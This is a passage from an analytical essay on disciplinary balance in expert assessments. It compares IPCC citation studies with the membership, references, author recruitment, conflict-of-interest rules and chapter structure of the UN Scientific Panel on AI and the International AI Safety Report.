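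Unlike these studies, *A Topography of Climate Change Research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) compared the IPCC's references with the research it had to choose from. The study collected 406,191 publications on climate change up to the end of 2018 from the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, and matched them with references from all the published IPCC reports. It took each publication's discipline from the index's own categories. It also divided the publications more finely into 140 topics using topic modelling, in which software groups publications by the words that tend to occur together.

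They agreed with the critics that the IPCC under-represented social science in 2001. But by the 2013–2014 assessment, social science had become the most over-represented discipline, with a ratio of 1.32. Political science and geography were also better represented than economics. The under-represented disciplines were agricultural science and engineering.

The IPCC underrepresented some topics and overrepresented others relative to the literature. Biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil, was 3.61 times as prominent in the literature as in the IPCC's references, so its share of the references was about 0.28 times its share of the literature. The same ratio was about 0.30 for buildings, 0.82 for food and 2.22 for adaptation. Within mitigation, the IPCC cited research on policy and prices roughly in proportion to its share of the literature, and about 30% of that research was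 social science. It cited research on waste and cement at less than a third of the proportionate rate, and about 5% of that research was social science.

New topics were less well represented than old ones. About 34% of all topics were new and under-represented, while 10% were new and over-represented. This is probably partly because reports take a long time to produce and there is so much to read. IPCC reports once cited the equivalent of 60% of the climate studies in the index, but only 20% by the time of the study. For an assessment of AI, where hardly any topic is old, this pattern suggests checking the newest subjects first.

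Callaghan and colleagues do not recommend that the IPCC cite more or less of any kind of research. They write that a perfectly proportional report would not be the best one, and that the IPCC's experts can judge relevance better than an algorithm. They attribute any shortage of social science in assessments to how little of it researchers produce on climate.

### Why these findings can all be true

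| Count | What it covers | What it compares with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjurström and Polk | References in the 2001 assessment | Other fields in the same report | Earth sciences dominate, and economics dominates the social sciences |
| Victor | Coordinating lead authors in 2014 | Other authors in the same role | Nearly two-thirds of those on mitigation are economists |
| Callaghan and colleagues | References in the 2001 and 2013–14 assessments | Each field's share of the climate literature | Social science goes from under- to over-represented; engineering and agriculture are under-represented |

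Part of the disagreement comes from the dates, since both studies of the 2001 references found little social science. The rest comes from the denominators. Social science made up 10.1% of the publications that Callaghan and colleagues collected, and natural science 65.9%. If the IPCC cited social science at 1.32 times a share of about 10%, social science would still make up only around 13% of the matched references. A report can therefore over-represent social science relative to the literature and still consist mostly of natural science.

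The findings on economics are also consistent with each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that economics makes up 5% of the climate literature and 6% of the report's references, while political science makes up 0.5% of the literature and 0.75% of the references. Political science would have the higher ratio of reference share to literature share, at 1.5 against 1.2, but the report would cite eight works of economics for every one of political science. By Victor's count, economists also ran most of the chapters that would cite either field.

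Each finding has a different remedy. Whoever chooses the chapter heads should look at Victor's numbers, because a selection committee can change the economists' dominance among chapter heads. Someone planning a chapter on industry should look at the ratios for cement and waste, and send its authors to the engineering journals. The co-citation study is most useful to whoever draws up the outline, because authors may never read each other's sources if each field has its own chapter.

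The ratio can leave out relevant political science, a weakness that bears directly on Victor's complaint. In *Disciplines* (2022), a review of how the IPCC uses academic fields, Arthur Petersen notes that political science matters to climate policy but does not treat climate change as a central topic. A study of why countries break trade treaties could help the author of a chapter on climate treaties, but a search for climate publications would miss it. Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they also miss some books, some small journals and most reports from outside academic publishing. They correctly reply that missing works change the result only if the IPCC cites them at a different rate from the rest, but nobody can check that rate for works in neither pile.

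The denominator varies with the search, even within one database. In *Climate change science is evolving toward adaptation and mitigation solutions*, Khojasteh, Haghani and colleagues (2024) also searched the Web of Science, for the years 1990 to 2021. They looked for climate terms in titles, added the contents of specialist climate journals, and found 129,494 articles, less than a third of the earlier total. They also found that research had shifted from physical science towards impacts, adaptation and mitigation. If the IPCC had kept its mix of references the same for those three decades, its ratio for physical science would still have risen, because physical science's share of the literature fell.

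The assessment also influences the literature. Petersen describes how IPCC authors point out gaps in the published research and then fill those gaps themselves, and how some modellers publish far more before each report. A ratio close to 1 can therefore mean that the IPCC represented a field fairly, or that its researchers wrote what they expected the IPCC to cite.

### The UN Panel's members

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes each of the 40 members in a few sentences. In the count below, a member belongs to computing if the biography describes their research or post as computer science, AI, data science or a closely related field, and mentions no training or professorship in another discipline. Members who combine computing with another field, or whose field is unclear, are classed as doubtful.

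On this rule 27 members belong to computing and four clearly do not: Maria Ressa (journalism), Mark Coeckelbergh (philosophy), Melahat Bilge Demirköz (physics) and Sonia Livingstone (children's rights in digital settings). The other nine are doubtful:

- Aleksandra Korolova is a professor of both computer science and public affairs.
- Martha Palmer works in computer science and linguistics.
- Román Orús is a professor of physics who co-founded a quantum-AI company.
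- Bilal Mateen trained as a physician and is chief AI officer of a health organisation.
- Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, now runs AI products.
- Andrei Neznamov works on AI governance, and his biography names no discipline.
- Awa Bousso Dramé is an AI scientist who heads a company called CoastGIS, and the subject of her doctorate is missing.
- Haitao Song and Jian Wang have biographies about technology and leadership that mention no field of research.

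Computing therefore has between 27 and 36 of the 40 members, or 68% to 90%. Korolova, Palmer, Song and Wang seem closer to computing than to any other discipline, and adding them to the lower count gives 31, or 78%. Short biographies can also leave out what a member studied. Wang studied psychology at Hangzhou University before he built Alibaba's cloud business, but his entry names the university and not the subject.

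| Field | Clear members | Doubtful members |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 27 | 9 |
| Physics | 1 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 0 |
| Journalism | 1 | 0 |
| Children and digital media | 1 | 0 |
| Law or public policy | 0 | 2 |
| Economics | 0 | 1 |
| Medicine | 0 | 1 |
| Linguistics | 0 | 1 |
| Geography | 0 | 1 |

(The doubtful members appear under computing and, where the biography suggests one, under their other field.)

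No biography indicates expertise in microbiology, chemistry, political science, sociology, education, security studies, anthropology or safety engineering. Psychology is also unrepresented, unless one counts Wang's studies or Livingstone's training as a social psychologist. Expertise is therefore thin across the seven areas in which the Panel could not draw confident conclusions. Teo could help with productivity and the labour market, and Livingstone with effects on individuals. The nearest to a specialist in chemical and biological misuse is a physician who now works on digital health.

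The UN instead groups the members by their area of work on AI, from core technical AI to AI policy, ethics and impact. A computer scientist who studies fairness fits the last category as well as a lawyer does. At least seven of the 27 mention responsible AI, governance or effects on society in their biographies. The UN's description and the count above are both accurate, but only the count shows how few members learned to judge evidence outside computing.

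"Computing" is a broad label too. Four or five of the 27 study how people use computers, a field that routinely runs experiments with human participants. They would have less trouble with a psychology paper than somebody who designs algorithms would. A finer count would separate them, although they would still not be the right experts to assess a fall in graduate hiring.

### The references in the two AI assessments

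The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 386 references. Taking every fifth one, from number 5 to number 385, gives a sample of 77. Each entry is classified by the field of its journal or conference, except that preprints, reports and articles in general journals such as *Nature* are classified by their question and method. Eighteen entries have no single discipline because they are treaties, official guidance, news stories, company documents, web pages or, in one case, the International AI Safety Report. Excluding them leaves 59 entries.

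| Discipline | Entries | Share of the 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 19 | 32% |
| Economics and business | 11 | 19% |
| Natural and environmental science, other engineering | 6 | 10% |
| Law and human rights | 5 | 8% |
| Political science and policy | 5 | 8% |
| Psychology | 5 | 8% |
| Education | 3 | 5% |
| Medicine | 2 | 3% |
| Sociology and media research | 2 | 3% |
| Philosophy | 1 | 2% |

These figures are rough. With a sample of this size, computing's share could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and a second coder would classify some entries differently. For example, a test of how well AI does paid work could go under economics, and an experiment on how flattering chatbots affect people could go under computing. Moving the six most doubtful entries out of computing would lower its share to 22%, while moving four others in instead would raise it to 39%. Counting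 treaties and official guidance as law would raise law from five entries to ten. The list also includes some works more than once. A paper on machine translation in healthcare and a volume of OECD school results each appear three times. Repeated works were more likely to be sampled, although none was sampled twice.

Even allowing for all this, the references come from a far wider mix of disciplines than the members do. Computing supplies at least two-thirds of the members but probably less than half of the research they cite. The Panel has to read widely because it covers seven domains. It also had help from twelve people whom a count of members leaves out. Its report lists them: nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including the human rights office and UNESCO, and three people from UN University who supported the editing and drafting.

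The economics row is the most worrying, because about a fifth of the coded references come from economics and business and the Panel has at most one economist. A computer scientist can easily find and cite a working paper on wages, but is unlikely to have heard any serious objections economists raised to it at a seminar. Reading widely in a field where nobody on the team can spot a weak study may even be riskier than leaving the field out, because the references make the conclusion look well supported.

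Calculating a representation ratio from the 32% would require a map of the AI literature, and the result would depend largely on which map was used. Suppose, using invented figures, that computing supplies 80% of all publications that mention artificial intelligence, most of them about building it, but only 20% of those on AI's effects on people. The Panel's ratio for computing would be 0.4 by the first search and 1.6 by the second. The two searches would give different results in practice too, and a critic could pick whichever suits the argument. The choice of index also matters, because only two of the sample's 19 computing entries appeared in journals. A database that covers mainly journals would miss most of what the Panel used from that field.

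A useful count of the disciplines in the 2026 International AI Safety Report would list writers, advisers and commenters separately rather than give a single percentage, because their roles were so different. An economist who sent comments on one section had much less say than a writer who decided what to do with them. People would also be classified by training or research rather than affiliation, since a philosopher may work at an AI institute and a computer scientist at a school of public policy. The count of references would need its own denominator, because the report leaves out subjects such as copyright and bias, on which the UN Panel cites a good deal of research.

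### Why a headcount does not show influence

IPCC lead authors decide which bodies of literature matter for their chapters. Petersen describes an informal ranking behind these decisions, with the physical sciences at the top, biology, engineering and economics in the middle, and the qualitative social sciences and humanities at the bottom. A researcher from a low-ranking field can take part in the whole assessment and still have very little influence on it.

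Evidence from within a high-ranking discipline can also be left out. Petersen was a Dutch government delegate in 2007, when the IPCC was deciding what to write about sea level. Its models gave a maximum rise of 59 centimetres by 2100, with no allowance for faster melting of the ice on Greenland and Antarctica. Palaeoclimatologists, who study past climates, knew of periods when the sea had risen by several metres in a century. Petersen tried to persuade the authors to give an expert judgement of the upper limit that took such evidence into account, but they agreed only to state that they could not give one. Researchers who later interviewed participants found that a reorganisation of the chapters had given sea-level modellers the central role. The IPCC did not publish a plausible upper estimate, of two metres, until 2021. Palaeoclimatologists are earth scientists, so a count by discipline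 would have placed them in the dominant group throughout.

Experts from a newly included discipline can be hard to integrate, as Petersen reports of the first philosophers to join the IPCC, for the 2013–14 assessment. They worked differently from the other authors in both the drafting and the plenaries, and they also drew on literature older than the last few years, to which the other authors typically confined themselves.

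A discipline with few seats can still have a large influence. Journalism has one of the Panel's 40 seats, but Ressa is co-chair, and one of the eight main findings in the preliminary report is that AI can erode a society's shared reality, a subject she has campaigned on for years. Livingstone's field also has one seat, and another of the eight findings mentions children's rights. Neither case proves that one person was responsible. If one person was, then a single seat can be enough for a discipline to influence the report, but the Panel had nobody else who could have told Ressa or Livingstone that they had misread their own field.

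Reference counts also don't show how much each source matters to an assessment. Thirteen consecutive entries in the Panel's list are for open language models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and they support little more than the statement that organisations in various countries have released them. The conflicting American and Danish findings on young workers' jobs come from one working paper each, so they add only two references to the count.

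Sorting by discipline also hides who did the research and in what language. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report* found that 99.95% of the references in the 2021 report on physical science were in English, which leaves about seven in all other languages. Three of the UN Panel's 386 entries have titles in a language other than English: a French government web page and two Russian posts about new AI models. The Panel therefore apparently cites no research in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic.

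To see which fields influenced an assessment, someone has to trace its main statements back to the works behind them, which takes longer than counting names. *Climate-economic models overrepresented in policy assessments* (2025) did this for the IPCC's policy statements. It found that the reports cite one type of climate-economic model at least 10 times as often as its share of the climate policy literature would suggest, and that the Summaries for Policymakers cite it 20 times as often.

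## Choosing authors and dividing the work among them

Counting and source-tracing can start only after a report is published. Organisers who want a different mix of disciplines have to act earlier, when they recruit authors and when they divide the work into chapters. Recruitment differs considerably among the IPCC, the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report.

### Three ways of recruiting

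Governments approve an outline of the chapters for each IPCC report before the call for authors goes out. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hannah Hughes, 2025), a draft for people planning a similar body on antimicrobial resistance, describes how people are then nominated. Each member government has a focal point, an office that passes the call to the country's experts and sends names back. The bureau and non-profit organisations with observer status can also nominate people. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani, 2025) notes that nominees supply a CV, their relevant publications and their field of expertise.

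The bureau of each working group picks authors from these names. It looks for the expertise the outline calls for, and tries to balance regions, genders, institutions and disciplines and to mix experienced authors with newcomers. The lists then go back to governments in plenary. According to Geden (2025), the cycle that ended in 2023 had more than 700 selected authors and many more contributing authors.

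The open call for the UN Panel drew more than 2,600 applicants, about 65 per place, from fields that included machine learning, public health, cybersecurity, child development and human rights, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Particle.news is an aggregator, but the claim is plausible because all three bodies help run the Panel's secretariat. On 4 February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names, one for each place.

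The Assembly voted on the whole list eight days later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (Paraguay and the United States) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

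The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", which is mainly an objection to the body's existence. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions and a management role at a state-owned bank. Britain did not object to the list, but urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, no delegate complained that a discipline was missing, and Mexico's delegate praised the balance of disciplines. A government that wanted an economist would have had little leverage anyway, because it could only accept or reject all 40 people together.

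The International AI Safety Report began when the British government, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned Bengio to chair it. By Bommasani's count, he led 96 experts on the first full edition, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The interim edition, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), lists the advisers by country. Australia's was Bronwyn Fox, a materials scientist at its national research agency. Governments nominate the advisers but not the writers, whom the chair and the secretariat appear to recruit directly. This is fast, because a chair who notices that the report needs an economist can phone one the same day, but nobody else is responsible for filling the gaps he misses.

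### Where a field can drop out

Some fields have no nominees because the people supplying names don't know anyone in them. Hughes reports that most IPCC focal points work in environment or climate departments, or in the weather service. Officials there can easily name climatologists but may not know any sociologists. Governments asked for AI experts would probably turn to their digital ministries and miss some fields for the same reason.

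Recruiting authors at computing conferences would narrow the search further. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to organise scientific consensus on AI policy, and points out that it drew over 16,000 people from a variety of disciplines in 2024. NeurIPS is a reasonable place to find out what AI researchers agree on, but a labour economist or a microbiologist who has never written a machine-learning paper has little reason to attend, so most rows of a coverage grid would stay empty.

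An open call lets experts apply without going through nominators, but its wording affects who thinks they should apply. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its members as appointed for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields". An epidemiologist could read that and wrongly conclude that the Panel does not want people in her field. Some people from public health did apply. The UN could publish the number of applicants and appointees in each field at almost no cost, which would show whether few public health experts applied or many applied and the reviewers passed them over.

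Reviewers can also leave out a field because of how they measure merit. According to Hughes, the IPCC's support staff check nominees' institutions and publication records. Machine-learning researchers are often named on a dozen or more papers a year, while a legal scholar may spend several years on a book, so comparing their publication lists directly makes the legal scholar look unproductive. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each applicant with others in the same field. The choice of reviewers matters too. If Particle.news is right, none of the UN's bodies for health, labour or crime took part, though each would have known experts for several of the Panel's evidence gaps.

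Balancing the seats on a panel by region, gender and discipline at once is harder than balancing them by any one of these. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* quotes Guterres calling the panel multidisciplinary, geographically diverse and gender-balanced. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that co-chair Maria Ressa said the 40 members come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two. By the UN's regional groups, 15 members are from Western Europe and similar countries, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe.

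The order of selection then matters a lot. Selectors who start with the best-known applicant from each of 37 countries have three places left to fill gaps in disciplines. If they start with the ten scarcest fields and take the best person in each from any country, they have 30 places left to balance regions and genders. The UN has not said which order it used. With 65 applicants per place, it could probably have balanced regions without leaving out microbiology or political science.

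A field can also go unrepresented even when selection is unbiased. Suppose 3% of applicants are epidemiologists and the organisers fill the 40 places by lottery. The chance that no epidemiologist gets a place is 0.97^40, or about 30%. If ten fields each supply 3% of the applicants, typically about three of them will get no places. Organisers therefore have to reserve places for essential fields.

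To reserve places, though, they need to know what the report will cover. The IPCC has an approved outline when it chooses authors, so a bureau can see that a chapter on buildings lacks an architect. The UN filled the places on its Panel first, for three years. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Guterres told the members at their first meeting to set their priorities and form working groups in the months ahead. This order suits a standing body that has to respond to events, but it leaves the members to find outside experts for whatever topics they choose.

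### Who controls the text

A discipline's influence depends on the role its experts get. The IPCC has five main roles in a chapter team:

| Role | Main tasks | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating lead author | Runs the chapter, usually with one colleague | High: settles the structure and steers disagreements to a conclusion |
| Lead author | Assesses the literature and drafts sections | High for those sections, and a say in the whole chapter |
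| Contributing author | Supplies a passage, figure or data on request | Low: the lead authors can rewrite or drop it |
| Review editor | Checks that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments | Indirect: can insist on an answer but does not write the chapter |
| Chapter scientist | Finds literature, manages references, checks consistency | Informal: affects what the authors read |

A discipline needs at least one lead author if it has its own row in the grid and its evidence could change the answer. An organiser who discovers late that a chapter needs a lawyer can bring one in as a contributing author to write a factual paragraph, such as a description of which countries punish unauthorised access to computers. But if the legal question affects the chapter's main conclusion, the lawyer should be a lead author, because contributing authors don't take part in deciding how to word that conclusion.

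People outside the chapter teams also have some control over the reports. Each working group has a technical support unit of five to ten people who help select authors, organise meetings and check drafts. The government of the developed-country co-chair normally pays for the unit and hosts it at the co-chair's institution. Hughes writes that this has let the scientific visions and research networks of developed-country co-chairs dominate the reports, although co-chairs from developing countries have had more support in later cycles.

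In the Safety Report, the writers correspond to the IPCC's lead authors, and the government-nominated advisers are closer to reviewers.

### Authors from low- and middle-income countries

The IPCC has tried for more than thirty years to widen participation, so there is more evidence on this than on most parts of author selection. Much of the gap in participation between developed and developing countries arises at nomination. For the assessment published in 2007, only half of the focal points in developing countries nominated any authors, compared with over 90% in developed countries. Scientists in developing countries have complained that focal points do not know who the experts are, or give politics more weight than qualifications. Some were nominated instead through an international organisation or a richer country's focal point.

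The IPCC responded by requiring every chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and chapters normally have two or more. One of each chapter's two coordinating lead authors also comes from a developing country, and a trust fund pays for travel. Participation has risen, and Hughes calls the 2015–2023 cycle the most diverse yet in gender and developing-country participation.

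A place on the list has not always meant a share in the writing. Hughes's account, which rests on more than 40 interviews, surveys, roundtables and her own observation, contains several reasons:

- Many authors could not read the journals they had to assess. Publishers gave free access to the physical-science authors for the 2007 report, but some authors of the 2014 mitigation report still relied on colleagues to send them papers.
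- When the pandemic moved meetings online, poor connections left some authors "cut off from the process altogether", in the words of one colleague.
- Coordinating lead authors in rich countries often have a research assistant. Their counterparts frequently do not, and some authors have dropped out as the work piled up.
- People whose travel the trust fund pays for have had to leave before the end when plenary meetings overran.

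Authors who drop out stay on the published list, so counting names overstates participation. An organiser who wants to know how well a rule works should ask who drafted each section.

These findings are good evidence of what stops people from taking part, but much weaker evidence of how the reports would have differed if more people had. Wider participation probably matters most where the answer depends on local knowledge. The UN Panel notes that scams in East Africa may run through mobile-money platforms in local languages, which an expert on American bank fraud could easily miss.

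Appointing chapter scientists is one of the cheaper remedies. The impacts and mitigation groups introduced the role for the 2013–14 reports, both to help overstretched authors and to let the chapter scientists learn how assessments work and meet researchers abroad. An AI body could quickly do the same, recruiting chapter scientists from the disciplines it lacks as well as from under-represented countries.

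The UN Panel lists its members' nationalities but not where they work. Hoda Heidari (Iran), Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal) and Rita Orji (Nigeria) all teach at universities in North America. They may know their home countries very well, and they probably have access to journals and a stable internet connection. But a Panel that relied mainly on such members could meet every regional target and still have few people who see each day how AI works in a Nigerian hospital or a Senegalese tax office. Paid help and library access for researchers who live in those countries might fix that, but eight days of travel money would not.

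### Ties to companies and governments

Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the Panel's 40 members hold primary posts at large American technology firms. Both members listed for the United States are university professors, so all four hold their seats under other nationalities. Balancing the Panel by country therefore did not balance it by employer. The count of four also excludes members who work for smaller or non-American companies. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, lists the private sector among five sources of members, with academia, civil society, government and international organisations.

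One reason to include company researchers is that their employers hold much of the evidence, including lessons from training and testing that never appear in a paper. A university researcher might take a published benchmark score at face value, while someone who has run such tests knows which settings inflate it. Excluding everyone with industry ties would also remove many academics, because companies fund much AI research.

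However, an employee has a stake in the conclusions. Oweke points out that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. Even an honest researcher may know from confidential work that a claim is wrong but be unable to say so. The four seats also won't bring in the missing disciplines if they go to more people from computing.

Four members could hardly push through a conclusion that the other 36 reject, but they could more easily weaken one that the others support. According to The National, Ressa said that the members required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Under such a rule, a few determined objectors can get a sentence softened or dropped. How easily they can do this depends on what counts as "broad", which the Panel has not defined.

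The safeguards are thin so far. As UN experts on mission, the members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not cover shares. An employee whose savings are in company stock has a reason to play down a risk without anybody telling her to. Guterres mentioned conflict-of-interest safeguards at the first meeting, but in July Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no declarations of individual members' interests. They compare three existing systems:

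- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues point out that readers cannot judge undisclosed conflicts of interest. They recommend public declarations for each member, a standing committee, rules on when members must step aside, and attention to balance within author teams. The proposal is sound, and the rules on stepping aside are probably its most useful part. Company researchers could explain how they test models and answer questions about the results, but leave the room when the authors decide how much to trust their employer's tests. The same should apply to people employed by states. Ukraine could then have raised its objection under these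 rules instead of on the floor of the General Assembly.

Financial declarations would still not reveal authors' intellectual interests. Tucker and colleagues say that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of its most prominent members. They do not question anyone's integrity, and the emphasis may well be right. But an author who has argued for years that a risk is serious should not be the only person weighing the evidence for it. Adding a second author from another field would address this problem better than requiring a declaration of interests.

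### Three ways of dividing the work

After choosing authors, the organizers of an assessment have to decide who writes with whom. The IPCC's working groups divide the subject largely by discipline. This puts specialists with colleagues who can tell a good study from a bad one, and it lets each group work at its own pace. The weakness is that the groups depend on each other's results. Impact researchers need projections from the climate scientists, and mitigation researchers need to know which impacts their policies would avoid, so an error or an unsuitable assumption can pass from one report to the next. Bjurström and Polk found separate citation patterns in the 2001 assessment, which is what one would expect from authors who mostly meet people in their own discipline.

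The alternative is to give each team one policy question and experts from every discipline that question needs. The IPCC did this in 2018, when its three working groups jointly produced a special report on 1.5°C of warming. IPBES works this way for topics such as pollinators, and the International AI Safety Report comes close by devoting a section to each risk. A mixed team can follow a causal chain from start to finish. However, this approach requires more experts from disciplines that may already be scarce. A panel with one economist and four economic questions has to put her on four teams or leave three without an economist. A small mixed team may also have only one specialist in a field and nobody qualified to challenge them, a problem the UN Panel already has with Ressa and Livingstone.

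IPBES adds a shared conceptual framework, which its member governments adopted in 2013. It is a diagram with six elements:

1. nature itself
2. what nature contributes to people, such as food and clean water
3. things people have made, including buildings, technology and knowledge
4. institutions and other indirect drivers of change
5. direct drivers, such as pollution and land clearing
6. a good quality of life

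Arrows in the diagram show how each element affects others. In an assessment of pollinators, a chemist can place pesticides under direct drivers, an entomologist can place bees under nature, and an agronomist can place the pollinated crops under contributions to people. A political scientist can add the farm subsidies that encourage spraying. Each can then see whose findings they depend on. The diagram also has terms from other knowledge traditions beside the scientific ones, such as "Mother Earth" beside "nature", so that indigenous experts do not have to translate everything into ecological terms.

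Using the same terms does not give people the same standards of proof, and choosing the terms can cause disputes. When IPBES replaced the established term "ecosystem services" with "nature's contributions to people", researchers who had built careers on the old term objected that it already covered most of what the new one did. Negotiating a framework also takes time, and an annual AI assessment has little to spare.

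The UN Panel already has the beginnings of a shared framework in its preliminary report, a diagram that runs from AI technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. In this scheme, access alone creates no value, since firms first have to change how they work. Labour economists and machine-learning researchers could both use the diagram to explain why better models have not yet raised productivity much. It fits misuse less well, since exposure to misuse does not depend on adoption. The members could make it usable for most risks by adding the people affected and the response, which would take a few days if they did not insist on perfect definitions.

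### The UN Panel's seven domains

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides its findings into seven domains:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture
3. economic implications
4. security, systems and environmental implications
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
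7. management, governance and reliability

The list mixes two principles. The first and third domains each belong mainly to one discipline, while the others are collections of topics. The fourth is the oddest, covering cyberattacks, loss of control, synthetic media, water use and electronic waste. A cybersecurity researcher and a hydrologist working on that chapter cannot check each other's figures, so they gain little from writing together. Deepfakes also come up in three domains, the fourth, fifth and sixth.

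Some discrepancies suggest that nobody with the right training compared the parts. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. According to the economics chapter, roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes the year and omits the country, so a reader in Kenya could mistake an American finding for a global one. The summary also states that automated chemistry laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold, but the applications chapter reports a more than tenfold increase in data throughput. A chemist would know that collecting data ten times as fast does not mean finding useful materials ten times as fast.

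Larger gaps appear when a risk crosses several domains. The novice seeking a biological weapon is a good test:

| Link in the chain | Domain it would fall under | What that chapter mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants to do it | Security, systems and environment | Cyberattacks, control of AI, environmental costs |
| A model gives usable help | AI science; governance | Capabilities; ways of testing and overseeing AI |
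| The novice succeeds in the laboratory | Societal applications | Benefits, including automated laboratories |
| The novice obtains materials | Security; governance | As above, with little on suppliers |
| The agent spreads and health services respond | Societal applications | Screening, diagnosis and help for health workers |

The biologists and public health experts would naturally work on the applications chapter, whose main message is that specialised AI already brings measurable gains. That chapter does not mention biological misuse. The security chapter has only one sentence on it, in a box about cyberattacks. No chapter traces the steps by which using a chatbot could lead to an outbreak, though the members return to the subject in their list of evidence gaps.

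For example, the present structure does not require anyone to ask whether automated laboratories would help novices, a question no single discipline can answer. If these laboratories can run experiments with little human skill, they might remove the step at which most novices fail. They might also make no difference, because few people have access to one and the operators would notice a strange order. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether a model could control the equipment, a microbiologist which steps would still need practised hands, and a security scholar who could gain access.

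A cross-chapter team could recover such a question. The IPCC has a precedent in its 2022 report on impacts, which contains seven cross-chapter papers on subjects such as mountains, polar regions and cities by the sea. There is little evidence on how far those papers improved the report, so the procedure below is a suggestion:

1. Before drafting starts, take each major risk's coverage grid and mark which chapter will deal with each link.
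2. Where the links fall in three or more chapters, or a link falls in none, appoint a team of five or six with an author from each chapter and outsiders for the empty rows.
3. Give one person responsibility for the whole chain, preferably somebody who does not head any of the chapters.
4. Have the team write two or three pages of its own, and require the chapter heads to explain any passage that contradicts them.

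The last step matters because a team that can only send comments has no more standing than a contributing author. The team also has to meet early, because once the chapters are complete, their authors will defend what they have written. If an epidemiologist raises a question about the fifth link at that stage, the authors will probably add a footnote rather than revise the chapter.

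## Deciding what counts as evidence

An epidemiologist on an author team can cite only the evidence that the assessment's rules allow. The same rules usually apply to every field, but they suit some better than others because researchers publish in different ways. Medical researchers register a trial and report it in a journal. Computer scientists post a preprint, a paper not yet formally reviewed, and may later present it at a peer-reviewed conference. Legal scholars work from statutes and court decisions, and much American commentary appears in student-edited law reviews. An anthropologist may spend two years in one place and then write a book about it. AI companies post test results on their own websites, often on the day they release a model.

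A rule that admitted only peer-reviewed journal articles would suit medical researchers, but it would exclude much of the newest work in computing and prevent lawyers from citing the law itself. By Bjurström and Polk's count, such articles made up 84% of the references in the IPCC's 2001 report on physical science, 59% in its report on impacts and 36% in its report on mitigation. The rule would therefore have excluded nearly two-thirds of the mitigation report's references.

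### The IPCC's source rules

The IPCC has always let its authors use sources other than journals. Its procedures (IPCC, 2018) give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists, but also allow grey literature, meaning material from outside peer-reviewed journals and books, such as reports by governments, companies and research institutes. Chapter teams must check the quality and validity of every source, and have an extra responsibility when they use grey literature. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of scientific results are not acceptable.

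Two of the smaller rules would make a difference for AI. If a source is not publicly available, authors must provide a copy, which the secretariat keeps and reviewers can ask to see. An author could therefore rely on a test that a company had shown her in confidence only if the company let reviewers read it too. Any source in a language other than English needs an English summary, so a Brazilian lawyer who cites twenty court decisions in Portuguese would have to supply twenty summaries.

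Deadlines also keep out most preprints. For the 2021 report on physical science, journals had to accept papers by the end of January that year, about six months before the report came out. Climate scientists can tolerate that delay, but in AI, six months is long enough for a company to replace the model studied in a paper.

### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC stated in its 2007 report on impacts that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size would take far longer to melt. The IPCC had taken the date from a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation organisation. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which reported remarks by an Indian glaciologist. No published study supported it. The date may have begun as a misprint of 2350, because a Russian glaciologist had predicted in a 1996 report that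 glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink greatly by that year.

The wrong mix of disciplines made the error easier to miss. It appeared in the impacts group's chapter on Asia, while the IPCC's glacier specialists were mostly writing for the physical-science group. One of them, Georg Kaser, later said he had warned of the mistake in 2006, before publication.

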